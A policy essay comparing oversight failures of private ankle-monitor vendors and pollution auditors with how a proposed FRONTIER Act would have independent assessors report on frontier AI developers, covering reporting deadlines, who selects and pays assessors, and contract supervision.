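Ashtin Ursin, a 25-year-old rapper facing weapons and drug charges, left jail in Baton Rouge on 20 February 2026, more than six months after Act 416 took effect. The court had set bail at $180,100 and ordered a GPS ankle monitor and round-the-clock house arrest with limited exceptions. Ursin enrolled with a private company, Homebound Monitoring. On 31 March the court reduced the house arrest to 8 p.m. to 8 a.m., required him to live with his mother, and listed four permitted reasons to go out: medical appointments, court dates, church and the studio. News reports differ on whether he needed one of those reasons during the day too. That would affect the number of violations he committed in April, but not in the first six weeks.

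Prosecutors said in a motion that Homebound's own GPS reports showed between 967 and 1,181 violations by 29 April, according to WBRZ's *Baton Rouge man on ankle monitor made up to 1,181 bond violations*. These included 106 to 125 unauthorised trips, spread over at least 63 of the 69 days. The reports placed Ursin at a cinema, a golf venue and a shopping outlet, and at unapproved addresses overnight. From 21 to 24 April he was in Houston, where he made about 92 stops. Louisiana law requires a defendant on bond to get the court's written permission before leaving the state, and prosecutors found none in the record.

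None of this came to light through a report from Homebound. On 28 April an investigator from the district attorney's office asked for Ursin's location report. According to Hagan's commentary *Louisiana lets ankle monitor companies off the hook for accountability* (2026), which draws on local press reports, a Homebound employee texted Ursin the same day and told him to stay put. The report for 14 to 27 April alone showed at least 110 violations. "What's not good is that we find it ourselves," the district attorney, Hillar Moore, said in WBRZ's *Baton Rouge DA subpoenas ankle monitoring companies over alleged unreported violations* (2026). When Moore moved to revoke Ursin's bond on 4 May, federal authorities had already taken Ursin into custody on a separate indictment.

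Homebound produced a report that found no violation. According to WBRZ's *DA says Baton Rouge man violated ankle monitor conditions* (2026), the company reasoned that Ursin had communicated with its office about various events, and it listed music shows as a permitted exception. Ursin also said that Homebound had approved every trip, and he posted text messages that appear to show an employee approving them, one of which mentioned a "full day of partying". Moore replied that only a judge could approve a departure from the court's order, and prosecutors said that the terms Ursin signed in court did not mention music shows. Homebound has not answered journalists' questions, so its report is the closest it has come to defending itself publicly.

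If the messages are genuine, Homebound's staff knew about many of the trips in advance and treated a message to the office as a substitute for a judge's permission. That was a failure of judgment, whereas the Rayburn case looks more like a failure of attention. A faster alert would not have fixed either problem, because both companies' systems were already recording what happened.

The company's answer to a court-ordered subpoena left out much of the evidence about that judgment. Prosecutors said that Homebound had objected to or incompletely answered several of their ten requests, including those for the device's make and model, its user manual, reports of tampering, and all communications with Ursin. The missing communications included a group chat between Ursin, a Homebound employee and the surety who had guaranteed his bail. Only the messages could show who had excused the trips recorded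 in the GPS reports. Prosecutors asked the judge to order complete answers by 12 June. Moore was still in a legal dispute with the company at the start of July, and Hagan wrote in late August that nobody had yet made Homebound identify the employee who approved the trips.

Moore's office had also subpoenaed Magnolia Monitoring in May. By 2 July prosecutors had subpoenaed four of the eight companies that the local court approves, according to WBRZ's *Half of 19th JDC approved ankle monitor companies have been subpoenaed* (2026). In one of the cases that drew attention, a protective order barred a State Police lieutenant from going near his wife, her home or her workplace. The attorney general's office said his monitoring company, DTS, had never entered those addresses into its system. Without a zone to compare the readings with, the software would have raised no alert for the company to verify.

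### Why the new rules missed it

Hagan blames Act 746 and its one-day deadline for leaving the problem unsolved, but a stricter 30-minute rule had replaced that deadline before Ursin put on the monitor, and that rule didn't help either.

The legislature had written its list of events for cases like Rayburn's. The current statute, the Louisiana Legislature's *Electronic monitoring equipment*, still lists only the original four events, which do not include leaving home or breaking a curfew. None of Ursin's reported conditions involved an exclusion zone. A thousand violations may therefore have included few or no events that Homebound had to report within 30 minutes.

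The Louisiana Legislature's *Electronic monitoring programs* requires daily noncompliance reports, which should have covered his trips. But that section doesn't define noncompliance, and a company that thinks a man has complied will see nothing to report. A prosecutor who receives no report can't tell whether the man stayed at home, the company excused him or nobody looked. The penalties apply to information that the section on equipment requires, but the duty to send daily reports is in the next section, so a company that never sent one could argue that it faced no fine.

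The raw data also had a possible route to the court. State rules must give a judge or law enforcement agency simultaneous access to a company's monitoring records. Chief Judge Don Johnson told WBRZ that a vendor must connect its computer to one at the court to get approval, and that he was concerned about why the data wasn't transmitting. Ursin's readings may have reached a courthouse computer that nobody was watching, or the link may not have been working, in which case the court apparently didn't notice for more than two months.

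Even a prompt report can come too late to help. *Who's Watching?* (Holden, 2026), an investigation by the television station ABC15, reports that a man accused of murder in Maricopa County, Arizona, cut off his GPS monitor and was still at large four years later. A cut strap is one of the easiest events to report, since a device can detect it without anyone interpreting a court order. But the alert can give only the man's last position, so the case is weak evidence about whether vendors report honestly. By contrast, officials could still have found Rayburn and Ursin during the weeks when their monitors kept producing readings.

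### When the clocks start for AI

The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred. This is a better trigger than Louisiana's. If engineers have seen logs that plainly show someone copying a model's weights, the 72 hours have begun, even if managers haven't yet agreed to call it theft. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

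For very large developers, the independent verification organization (IVO) would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The IVO's lead assessor would have to certify that the report is accurate and omits nothing material. The developer would then have 14 days to tell the IVO how it plans to fix any problems, and the IVO would have seven more days to give an opinion on the plan.

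Between these reports, the IVO would have to send a supplemental report within seven days of determining that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid, that its recommended fixes were no longer adequate, or that the developer's account of its response had become inaccurate. If it determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce for a possible emergency order. Both deadlines start with the IVO's own determination, much as Louisiana's starts with the vendor's verification. For less urgent violations, the IVO could refer the developer to the Attorney General but wouldn't have to.

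Under SAFE, the industry draft, the company that ran the AI agent would report on itself, so it would have to recognise the event and decide to send the report.

### An assessor that excuses a known deviation

Suppose a very large developer promises in its published safety framework to test its best hacking model only on computers without internet access. Over ten weeks, its staff run a thousand tests with the connection switched on. They message their contact at the IVO about many of these tests, and are told that this is fine as long as they stay in touch. In its next report, the IVO finds that the developer followed its framework.

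The 72-hour incident rule wouldn't require the developer to report the tests, because nobody has stolen the weights, lost control of the model or suffered harm. The tests would fall outside the bill's definition of a critical safety incident, as Ursin's trips fell outside Louisiana's four events. If the model later used the connection to escape, the developer would have to report the loss of control, and the IVO's permission would be no excuse.

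Sending the IVO's report to both parties at once would not help much either, because in this example the IVO itself has softened it. The seven-day and 72-hour deadlines would never start, because an assessor that has approved the tests has made no adverse determination.

The annual compliance audit is more likely to disclose the tests, because its report must describe any material deviation from the framework and explain the rationale for it. An auditor who thought the tests were justified would still have to list them. Under a similar rule, Homebound would have had to report the trips and give Ursin's messages as the explanation, which a judge could have rejected. But the auditor would still decide which deviations were material, and might conclude that the IVO's permission meant there was no deviation. The audit could also come months after the tests.

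| Reporting duty | When the report is due | Would it reveal a deviation that the holder had excused? |
|---|---|---|
| Louisiana's violation report | 30 minutes after the company verifies one of four events | Not if the person only left home or broke curfew |
| Louisiana's noncompliance report | Daily | Only if the company regards it as noncompliance |
| FRONTIER Act incident report | 72 hours after the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief | Only if it leads to a critical safety incident |
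| FRONTIER Act annual audit | Yearly; the developer publishes it within 30 days of receipt | Yes, if the auditor regards it as a material deviation |
| IVO assessment report | At least every six months | Only if the IVO regards it as material |
| IVO supplemental report | Seven days after the IVO's determination | No, unless the IVO changes its mind |
| IVO emergency referral | 72 hours after the IVO's determination | No, unless the IVO changes its mind and sees an imminent catastrophic risk |

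The Under Secretary could revoke the licence of an IVO that covered up the tests, because the bill forbids IVOs from knowingly making a material misrepresentation or omission. The bill also rewards candour. If a model turned out to be inadequately safe, the IVO that verified it could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, which the developer then failed to carry out. But an IVO that sincerely thought the tests were acceptable could say that it hadn't knowingly omitted anything, which is close to Homebound's position. The bill would also protect licensed IVOs from most lawsuits over catastrophic harm.

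The Under Secretary could investigate directly by requesting the materials supporting the IVO's report or ordering a new assessment. In Baton Rouge, Moore's investigator made a similar request for Ursin's location data, which exposed the violations within days. However, the messages in which the IVO's contact approved the tests might not count as supporting materials, even though they would be the most important evidence, as the group chat was in Ursin's case. Nothing in the bill's section on IVOs would stop the contact from warning the developer that officials had started asking questions.

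Moore could also compare the GPS readings with an order that only a judge could change. The Under Secretary would compare the tests with a framework that the developer wrote and could rewrite, as long as it published a justification within 30 days of any material change. Because that justification would be public, a developer with an obliging assessor might prefer to ask privately for permission instead.

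Congress could fix much of this by requiring the IVO to list every departure from the framework that it knows about, along with any permission it gave, and to put its opinion of them in a separate part of the report. For serious departures, the reporting deadline could run from when the IVO receives the information, as Louisiana's did under Act 746 until August 2025. This would produce more false alarms, and a small government office could miss a serious entry among hundreds of trivial ones. But officials would at least learn of each departure and the excuse for it while they still had time to reject the excuse.

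## Who chooses and pays the holder

A monitoring company that reports a violation may lose a customer, because a defendant stops paying the daily fee if a judge revokes his bond and sends him back to jail. Finn and Skene (2022), reporters for the Louisiana newspaper The Advocate, found that the state's private monitoring companies get their money directly from defendants. Homebound Monitoring therefore probably had a financial reason to excuse Ashtin Ursin's trips, although nobody has shown that this was why it excused them.

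A holder's independence depends on who selects it, who pays it and who can dismiss it. These can be different parties. A county, for example, might choose the vendor and keep the right to dismiss it, while the people on monitors pay the fees. Dismissal is the easiest of the three to overlook, but a holder that has won the work still has to worry about losing it.

### Payment by the county, the wearer or a pool

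A county that pays a vendor from its own budget can withhold money for bad work. Its bill also rises with every extra month that a judge keeps someone on a monitor, which gives it some reason to ask whether the person still needs one. In user-funded monitoring, where the monitored person pays, the county can't withhold payment and doesn't pay for the extra months. Another option is a common pool, which collects money from taxpayers or from all the monitored parties and pays each holder at a set rate, so no single party can use the fee to reward or punish a holder.

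In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, CAM Systems supplies alcohol-detecting SCRAM ankle bracelets and charges defendants $12 to $24 a day. According to the news organisation Injustice Watch, the company billed more than $3 million to 1,067 people from 2017 through 2021. On average, they spent seven months on the device and owed nearly $2,800, or about $13 a day. One person wore it for almost four and a half years and was billed $26,600. CAM Systems hasn't said how much of the $3 million it collected, but it has sued dozens of people in small claims court over debts totalling more than $165,000.

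User funding can also let the vendor set the price. In Mohave County, Arizona, the SCRAM company contracted with individual defendants. The chief probation officer, Alan Palomino, told the legal news service Law360 that this arrangement meant his department was not liable for unpaid fees. A lawyer who challenged the arrangement said the company charged whatever it wanted. The company replied that courts and pretrial agencies agree to the prices.

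A higher fee doesn't necessarily pay for better supervision. Van Hopkins ran the company that was supposed to be monitoring Marshall Rayburn, as well as a monitoring programme in New Orleans with a bail bondsman, Matt Dennis. In March 2021, Dennis wrote to Hopkins accusing him of putting profit first. Finn and Skene report that Dennis objected to raising the daily fee from $6 to $10 and warned that Hopkins's methods risked "failing to actually supervise people". Rayburn killed his wife six months later. Dennis now runs a competing company, so he has a commercial interest in this account, but he gave the warning before the killing.

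### Choosing a vendor in New Orleans and Austin

A user-funded vendor needs a steady supply of defendants, which judges can provide. After the New Orleans sheriff stopped running the city's monitoring programme in 2016, judges turned to private companies. According to Sledge (2019), the city had no central contract, so individual judges or defendants chose the vendor. Court Watch NOLA, a non-profit that observes the city's courts, found that Judge Paul Bonin had sent 15 defendants to ETOH Monitoring in 2018, while four others in his court used a competitor, A2i.

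One of ETOH's two owners was Bonin's former law partner. Over several elections, the owners had given Bonin's campaigns $8,650 and lent them another $1,000, according to the Fifth Circuit's *Meade v. ETOH Monitoring* (2025), a federal appeals ruling in a lawsuit by two of the defendants. Hagan gives 23 referrals for the year, while Sledge and the ABA Journal's *Judge steered defendants to campaign contributor's ankle-monitor company, report says* both give 15. The defendants' lawyers, at the Institute for Justice, later used public records and other research to identify dozens more people Bonin had sent to ETOH between 2017 and 2019.

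ETOH sent Bonin monthly reports on who had paid. In October 2018 it asked whether it could release one defendant, Marshall Sookram, from his monitor. Bonin's assistant replied that it could once Sookram had paid his balance, which made his release depend on payment rather than on whether the public still needed protection from him. Sookram paid at least $500 that day, and the company removed the device immediately.

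Bonin told Sledge that he referred people to ETOH because he trusted it to keep track of them, and that he had had a bad experience with A2i in one case. After Court Watch contacted him, he told lawyers for five defendants that their clients could switch providers. The findings concern referrals and fees, and don't show that ETOH concealed any violations. Louisiana's Act 746 now bars judges, sheriffs and district attorneys from having a financial interest in a monitoring vendor, but the ban might not have covered Bonin, who had received money from ETOH's owners rather than owning part of the company.

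Travis County, Texas, which includes Austin, chose a single supplier for each type of device instead. In June 2019 its staff recommended giving the GPS, house-arrest and alcohol-monitor contracts all to Recovery Healthcare, the highest-scoring bidder. According to the Austin Monitor, the two losing bidders objected to a monopoly. One of them, Victim Safety First, had supplied GPS monitors to the county for a decade, and its owner complained that the county had cut the required experience from five years to one. Two defence lawyers had already complained that clients were staying in jail while they waited for the sole alcohol-monitoring vendor to come and fit a device. One of the lawyers argued that competition lowers prices and improves service. Recovery's chief operating officer said that an exclusive provider could help the county hold the vendor accountable. The commissioners put off the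 decision for two weeks.

Competition for defendants' business probably lowers fees and speeds up installation, but it could also reward the company that overlooks the most violations. Having the county pick the vendor removes that incentive. However, a county that picks only one may have no replacement ready when it wants to dismiss that vendor.

### *Harper* and the limits of due process

Private probation companies use a similar model. Human Rights Watch found that they typically charge governments nothing and earn all their revenue from the people they supervise. In *Harper v. Professional Probation Services* (2020), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit considered the legal consequences when such a company also makes decisions that affect its income.

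When people couldn't pay a fine, the city of Gardendale, Alabama, put them on probation under the company's supervision. They paid the company $40 a month. According to the complaint, the judge signed a form setting the sentence, then signed a blank one and gave it to the company to fill in. The company doubled Gina Harper's probation from 12 months to 24, which would have brought it another $480. It raised another woman's fine by $100 and gave a third person extra conditions. No judge reviewed the changes, and Harper went to jail for failing to comply.

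A lower court dismissed the case because the judge had signed the forms. The Eleventh Circuit reversed. It reasoned that due process forbids a judge to decide a case if a financial interest creates a "possible temptation" to be partial, and that the same rule applies to anyone who performs a judicial function, such as imposing a binding sentence. The court concluded that the company couldn't impose sentences impartially because its income depended on how long it kept people on probation. The court was ruling on whether the lawsuit could proceed, so it took the plaintiffs' account as true. The company had already left Gardendale in November 2017, and the city and the judge settled, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center's *Gina Harper et al. v. Professional Probation Services Inc. et al*.

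In the New Orleans case, by contrast, Bonin made the decisions himself. The Fifth Circuit held in May 2025 that unexceptional campaign donations and an old business partnership didn't create an unconstitutional risk of bias, and in July it refused to rehear the case. The court stressed in its May opinion that it wasn't ruling on whether Bonin's conduct was proper.

*Harper* would probably not help much with AI safety data. An assessor that advises a government official, who then decides what to do, doesn't impose a binding penalty. More importantly, the ruling protects the person under supervision from a company that profits by being harsh, but a developer that pays its assessor is more likely to get one that is too lenient. The developer would have no reason to sue, and members of the public would struggle to show that the assessor had denied them due process. Any protection against leniency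 would have to come from legislation.

### What the FRONTIER Act requires

The U.S. House bill would let developers hire and pay their own assessors. A large frontier developer could not make any payment for its annual compliance audit, or the amount, depend on the results. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other. The audit report would have to explain how the auditor manages conflicts of interest and disclose any that affect the people who worked on it.

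The bill leaves most of the corresponding rules for IVOs to regulation. The Under Secretary would write requirements on conflicts of interest and on reporting sources of funding. To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, and it could lose the licence if a material change compromised that independence. Its lead assessor would certify in each report that the IVO had no conflicts. Section 5 doesn't repeat the ban on fees that depend on results, though the regulations could easily add one.

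It isn't obvious how an IVO would demonstrate independence from the industry that all its customers belong to. The bill's sponsors seem to have expected this difficulty, because the bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on anything that threatens IVOs' independence.

Sections 4 and 5 also don't stop a developer from hiring the same firm as both auditor and IVO. A firm that had excused a departure from the developer's safety framework as IVO might later decide, as auditor, whether to list it. Nor do they stop a developer from replacing an assessor after a critical report, or require it to explain why. The developer couldn't suppress an IVO's report, because the Under Secretary would already have it, but it could choose who wrote the next one.

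| Arrangement | Who selects the holder | Who pays | Who can dismiss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travis County GPS monitoring, 2019 | County | Defendant, unless indigent | County |
| New Orleans monitoring, 2018 | Defendant or judge | Defendant | Defendant or judge |
| Gardendale probation | City | Person on probation | City |
| FRONTIER Act annual audit | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| IVO under the FRONTIER Act | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Developer | Developer; the Under Secretary can revoke the licence |

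The bill is weaker than the Travis County arrangement on selection and dismissal. It would let a developer replace a vendor that reports violations, which a defendant in Travis County can't do despite paying for the monitor.

### How renewal influences a fixed fee

The prospect of renewal can influence an assessor even if its fee for the current report is fixed. Suppose, for illustration, that an IVO makes a profit of $3 million a year from each client developer and expects to keep each one for five years, so each is worth $15 million. A critical report creates a 40 percent chance that the developer will leave. A soft report keeps the developer happy, but if officials discover that the IVO held something back, it loses its licence and all its clients.

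| Expected future profit | IVO with four clients | IVO with one client |
|---|---|---|
| Critical report | $54 million | $9 million |
| Soft report, 5 percent chance of discovery | $57 million | $14.25 million |
| Soft report, 20 percent chance of discovery | $48 million | $12 million |

With four clients, the IVO gains by softening its report if the chance of discovery is below 10 percent. With one client, it gains if the chance is below 40 percent. In general, if *q* is the chance of losing the client over a critical report and *n* is the number of equally valuable clients, the IVO gains by softening its report when the chance of discovery is less than *q*/*n*. An IVO with many clients would lose more revenue in a scandal and depends less on any one developer. But probably only a handful of companies would meet the bill's thresholds for very large developers, so most IVOs would have few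 clients.

The calculation leaves out professional pride, which would make some assessors honest even when honesty is against their interests. It also leaves out that other developers might notice that an assessor is lenient and hire it for that reason.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could take away its certification for inaccurate reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of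 factory in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably skipping measurements.

The trial ran through 2009 and 2010 and covered all 473 factories eligible for these audits in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned 233 factories to a new system and left 240 under the old one. In the new system, they chose each factory's auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, typically within about ten days. In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched these checks received more money, and the least accurate received less.

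Under the old system, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a factory as meeting the pollution limit, and many of the false readings fell just below it. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to file such a false reading. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come merely from hiring more honest firms. Factories in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest sites.

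This is strong evidence that the same auditors will behave differently when their incentives change. It is weaker evidence for assignment and pooled payment alone, because the researchers introduced them together with the higher fee and the repeat readings. Duflo and colleagues say they can't separate the effects, and argue that the changes depend on one another. Without random assignment, for example, an auditor who faced repeat checks might still profit from a reputation for leniency. Auditors under the old system already faced a limit on repeat work and the threat of decertification, so the FRONTIER Act's power to revoke licences might not achieve much by itself.

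Repeat checks would be harder in AI. Two teams that measure the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two IVOs could honestly disagree about whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Officials could still have a second team repeat some of the work, such as testing whether a model can break into a network. The bill allows the Under Secretary to tell the developer to obtain a new assessment, but if the repeat were ordered that way, the developer might choose the second team too. Ordering a different IVO to do the work would be closer to what happened in Gujarat.

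### The case for developer payment

If the monitored party doesn't pay, the money has to come from somewhere else. In October 2019 an Arizona appeals court ruled that counties had no authority to charge defendants for pretrial monitoring. Mohave County then stopped monitoring pretrial defendants. Palomino said his budget there had fallen by 15 percent in each of the previous four years. A defence lawyer told Law360 that defendants who could post bond went free without a monitor, while those who couldn't stayed in jail. In New Orleans, the sheriff's public programme had cost $400,000 a year before it ended in a budget dispute.

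Frontier developers can afford the fees, so the concern about charging poor defendants doesn't apply to them. A government that had to pay for every assessment might buy too few, or wait for Congress to approve the money while a developer released its next model. Developers may also know which assessors have the skills to test a particular system, and can hire them quickly. Brundage and colleagues, who proposed the AI Assurance Levels, favour private auditors partly because they don't want to rely entirely on governments for expertise, capacity and speed. But they want standard terms that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay.

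Public payment doesn't guarantee good supervision either. New Orleans dropped a city contractor in 2010 over concerns that its staff were slow to report violations. Sledge reports that the sheriff's office took over the programme and that the city's inspector general later criticised it for poor supervision and messy records.

These are good reasons for developers to provide the money, but weaker reasons to let them choose and dismiss the assessor. The FRONTIER Act offers a possible model for separating payment from control. Under the Act, large developers would pay fees to the Under Secretary to cover the cost of a registration scheme. Congress could create a similar levy for assessments, pay IVOs from it at set rates, and require the Under Secretary's consent before a developer replaced one. Developers could still object to an IVO that lacked the right expertise or worked for a competitor.

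An official who selected the IVOs could have favourites, as Bonin appears to have had. Random assignment would prevent this, but it needs enough qualified candidates. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms were working in the first year of the trial, and more wanted to join than the trial could use. If only two IVOs had the skills to assess a particular model, and one already worked for the developer's main competitor, random assignment would make little difference.

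## How governments supervise the contractor

A monitoring vendor can do poor work even if the county chooses it, pays it fairly and can dismiss it at any time, so someone in government has to notice when it does. Officials usually rely on a contract, which lets them compare the work with what they asked for and withhold money if it falls short. But some of what they want is hard to put in writing, and they don't always enforce the terms they did write.

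### Why a contract can't specify everything

A contract can require a vendor to staff its monitoring centre all night, but it can't easily require the operators to be experienced, or curious about a gap in the location data. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, built an economic model of this problem, with prisons as their main example. In the model, a government either employs a manager to run a service or pays a private owner to provide it. Whoever is in charge can put effort *e* into cutting costs, which saves *c(e)* but lowers the quality of the service by an amount worth *b(e)* to the public. The contract is too vague to forbid the cut, and although both sides can see that quality has fallen, neither could prove it in court.

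A private owner keeps all the savings, *c(e)*, and bears none of the lost quality, *b(e)*. The owner therefore keeps cutting until another dollar of effort saves only a dollar, or *c′(e)* = 1. The best outcome for everyone takes the lost quality into account, so cutting would stop earlier, where *c′(e)* − *b′(e)* = 1. A public manager needs the government's approval for a cut. The two bargain over the net gain, *c(e)* − *b(e)*, and the manager gets at most half of it.

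Suppose a vendor could replace its night operators with software and one person on call. Planning the change would take $30,000 worth of effort. The change would save $100,000 but make the service worth $90,000 less to the public. The vendor would gain $70,000 and go ahead, although the vendor and the public together would be $20,000 worse off. A county manager with the same idea could expect at most half of the $10,000 left after subtracting the public's loss from the savings, so the manager wouldn't put in $30,000 worth of effort.

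If the harm were only $20,000, the change would be worth making, and the vendor would still make it. The county manager could now expect up to $40,000, which is enough to justify pursuing it. But a manager whom the county could easily replace would get a smaller share. If that share were a quarter of the net gain, or $20,000, the manager wouldn't pursue the change, and the county would miss a good idea.

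In the model, private provision is therefore better when cutting costs does little harm to quality. It is also better when there is little to cut and public employees have weak incentives, because a private owner has more reason to invent improvements that it can sell to the government. Public provision is better when cuts destroy nearly as much value as they save, as long as improvements are unimportant or public managers have good incentives to make them. Hart and colleagues conclude that private provision is always cheaper, but that its quality may be higher or lower.

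They assume that cutting costs never does more harm than the savings are worth. This may be too generous to monitoring vendors, since one inattentive operator can contribute to a death. They also assume at first that officials act in the public interest, but they add in a footnote that lazy officials may fail to supervise contractors or enforce important terms, which weakens the case for privatisation. Audits of monitoring programmes have found many such failures.

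### Orange County's unread reports

The Orange County Internal Audit Department's *Internal Control Audit* (2012) covers two GPS programmes in California from July 2010 to June 2011. In one, the vendor Sentinel Offender Services fitted devices to low-risk people and monitored their alerts. The monthly average ranged from 239 to 321 people. In the other, six county employees monitored higher-risk people, using devices and software that the county rented from another company for $4.25 per person per day.

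The auditors rated the controls on the county-staffed programme adequate, but found six significant weaknesses in the contracted one. People on monitors paid the contractor, Sentinel, which paid the county a monthly fee to cover the county's own probation staff. The county had underbilled Sentinel by $47,343 for the year. The fee depended on the number of participants, which the county took from Sentinel's daily emails without checking. Sentinel paid three of its bills between 40 and 69 days late. The contract allowed the county to charge late fees of $200 a day, a total of $32,800, but it charged nothing.

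Sentinel also sent the required monthly reports, but the programme's staff and the contract administrator didn't know where they went. The vendor's quality control plan was undated and unsigned. The county had no formal process for comparing the vendor's performance with the contract.

The contract covered late payment, quality control and inspections, so gaps in it don't explain these failures. A staff shortage probably doesn't either, since the county had nine probation employees working on a programme of roughly 300 people. But it had not clearly assigned any of them to review the reports.

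The auditors' good rating for the county-staffed programme is weak evidence of how well it tracked people, because they reviewed billing and contract administration and excluded the monitoring itself and the software. According to Do's *O.C. terminates GPS firm for failing to track probationers*, a later review of 143 cases found more than 15 instances of "gross negligence", including Sentinel's failure to track some people for up to 28 days. The county ended the contract in 2013.

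### Los Angeles after the 2013 review

Los Angeles County's probation department had relied on Sentinel since 2008. When it reviewed the service in May 2013, it found faulty equipment and gaps in monitoring, according to KPCC's *Los Angeles County Probation Department finds flaws in electronic monitoring*. Sentinel had also moved people to inactive status without consulting probation officers and missed the 24-hour deadline for fitting devices.

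A county audit later that year found that one in four GPS devices was faulty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Audit* (2013). Between 1 August and 11 September, 23 high-risk sex offenders and 196 people released from prison wore these monitors. Officials told the newspaper they didn't know how long the devices had been failing or how many people had gone untracked. Sentinel blamed most of the problems on untrained probation officers and on people who hadn't followed directions.

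The county's probation chief, Jerry Powers, told the county's supervisors that inferior technology and a lack of training had contributed to the failure, but he summed it up as "a problem with oversight of a contract". His account is more credible because it faults his own department. Supervisor Michael Antonovich asked why the county hadn't fired Sentinel. Supervisor Gloria Molina replied that contractors will always get away with whatever they can and that the county had to fix itself first. By then Sentinel had agreed to supply better equipment and longer-lasting batteries, and KPCC reports that alerts had fallen by at least 25 percent. Fewer alerts don't necessarily mean better tracking, but the county had got some improvement without firing Sentinel.

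In August 2024 the county's sheriff, Robert Luna, recommended Sentinel for a new contract. He explained in a letter, which Los Angeles County (2024) published with the contract, that Sentinel was the "highest scoring qualified proposer" and that approval would ensure continued service. The sheriff's department is separate from the probation department, and had told the supervisors at the earlier hearing that it was satisfied with its own Sentinel contract. The recommendation may therefore have been reasonable, despite what happened in 2013.

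The 2024 contract also partly addresses the problem of incompleteness, because the county doesn't have to foresee every failure. The contract's definition of a deficiency includes substandard workmanship that stops the system from meeting its requirements, and the county's project director determines when this has happened. The director still has to look for these failures.

### A lapsed contract and audits without consequences

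In Cook County, Illinois, the alcohol-monitoring vendor CAM Systems worked without a written contract from January 2021. Injustice Watch reports that the chief judge's office didn't seek an extension because the pandemic had reduced referrals and it expected to close the programme. The office then kept the programme open. Its chief financial officer told county commissioners that it had an "implied contract", which Illinois law recognises. Even if he was right, an implied contract is unlikely to contain performance targets or a schedule of penalties. One commissioner proposed a full audit of the company's finances in the county and an independent study of whether the devices worked.

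Maryland uses licences as well. A private company needs one to monitor people in home detention, and a wilful violation of the licensing law carries a fine of up to $5,000 or up to a year in prison, according to FindLaw's *Maryland Code, Business Occupations and Professions § 20-701*. Staff of a state commission audit the companies against the rules and report the results, which nobody did in Orange County in 2011. But *Audits Show Years of Noncompliance in Maryland Home Monitoring Companies* (Kazanjian, 2025) found that auditors had reported for years that the two largest companies failed to meet licensing standards, and state officials had imposed no real consequences.

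Maryland later barred two companies from soliciting business because of their employees' behaviour in court. The Baltimore Sun's *2 Maryland home detention firms barred from soliciting business after ‘unacceptable’* quotes a letter in which the chief judge of the state's District Court described "physical or verbal aggression against one another in the courtroom". Seven companies had shared about $3.4 million in state subsidies for poor clients in the 2025 fiscal year, and five remained eligible afterwards. The state could evidently manage with fewer companies once it decided to act.

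### Programmes that public employees run

The Massachusetts probation service runs its own monitoring centre, with 64 employees and about 2,300 GPS alerts a day. The State Auditor's *Office of the Commissioner of Probation* (2021) covers July 2018 to June 2020, when the centre monitored 19,960 people. The auditors took random samples of 60 enrolments and 60 alerts for each type of device, GPS and alcohol. They compared the enrolments with the court orders, and logged in to the monitoring software to see what staff had done about each alert. They concluded that staff had entered the orders correctly and followed the rules on alerts.

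If the auditors found no errors in their sample of 60, they could be 95 percent confident that the true error rate was below 5 percent. But the centre received 392,971 of the more serious GPS alerts in those two years, so staff could still have mishandled nearly 20,000 of them. The audit is still better evidence than Orange County's rating, because the auditors tested the monitoring itself.

They also found weak control over who could use the software. Of 60 access request forms, 54 were missing or lacked required signatures, and 9 of 125 accounts belonging to departed employees were still active. The software belongs to two vendors, Attenti and SCRAM Systems, so this programme also depends on private companies.

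In Jacksonville, Florida, the sheriff's staff fit the devices and watch the map, while a vendor supplies the equipment, software and a call centre. *Jacksonville Sheriff's Office GPS Electronic Monitoring Program*, a June 2025 report by the Jacksonville Council Auditor's Office, covered court orders from April 2023 to March 2024. The auditors tested 149 randomly chosen cases and searched the records for people who were never enrolled. They found that one person had left jail on bail without a device and never received one. Staff had fitted three other devices late and had not always entered location restrictions correctly. DTS, the private company in Baton Rouge, made a similar mistake when it failed to enter the addresses from a protective order. Once a device was on, the Jacksonville sheriff's controls appeared to work.

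These public employees had no profits to protect, but the sheriff's office still lacked adequate written procedures for many critical tasks. Hart's model explains why a public manager might resist a harmful cost cut, but it doesn't predict that the manager will be well organised. The audits can't show which arrangement is better because the programmes differed in size, in the people they monitored and in what the auditors examined. Public operation probably removes one motive for hiding failures, but an outsider still needs to check individual cases.

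### Paying for attempts in England and Wales

England and Wales have a single national system that relies on two private vendors. Serco fits the ankle tags and watches the alerts, while Allied Universal supplies the equipment and monitoring software. The Ministry of Justice holds the contracts, and one of its agencies, HM Prison and Probation Service, supervises the vendors. The National Audit Office audits public spending for Parliament. Its July 2026 report, *Electronic monitoring*, found that this supervision had fixed some problems but not others.

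Serco took over in May 2024, and its backlog of visits to fit, check or remove tags rose from 1,200 to 7,000 by October. The ministry had written 14 performance targets but applied only four while the vendors moved to new systems, and none of the four covered fitting tags on time. The move finished 11 months late, so the reduced targets stayed in force longer than the ministry had intended. Serco often missed even those four targets.

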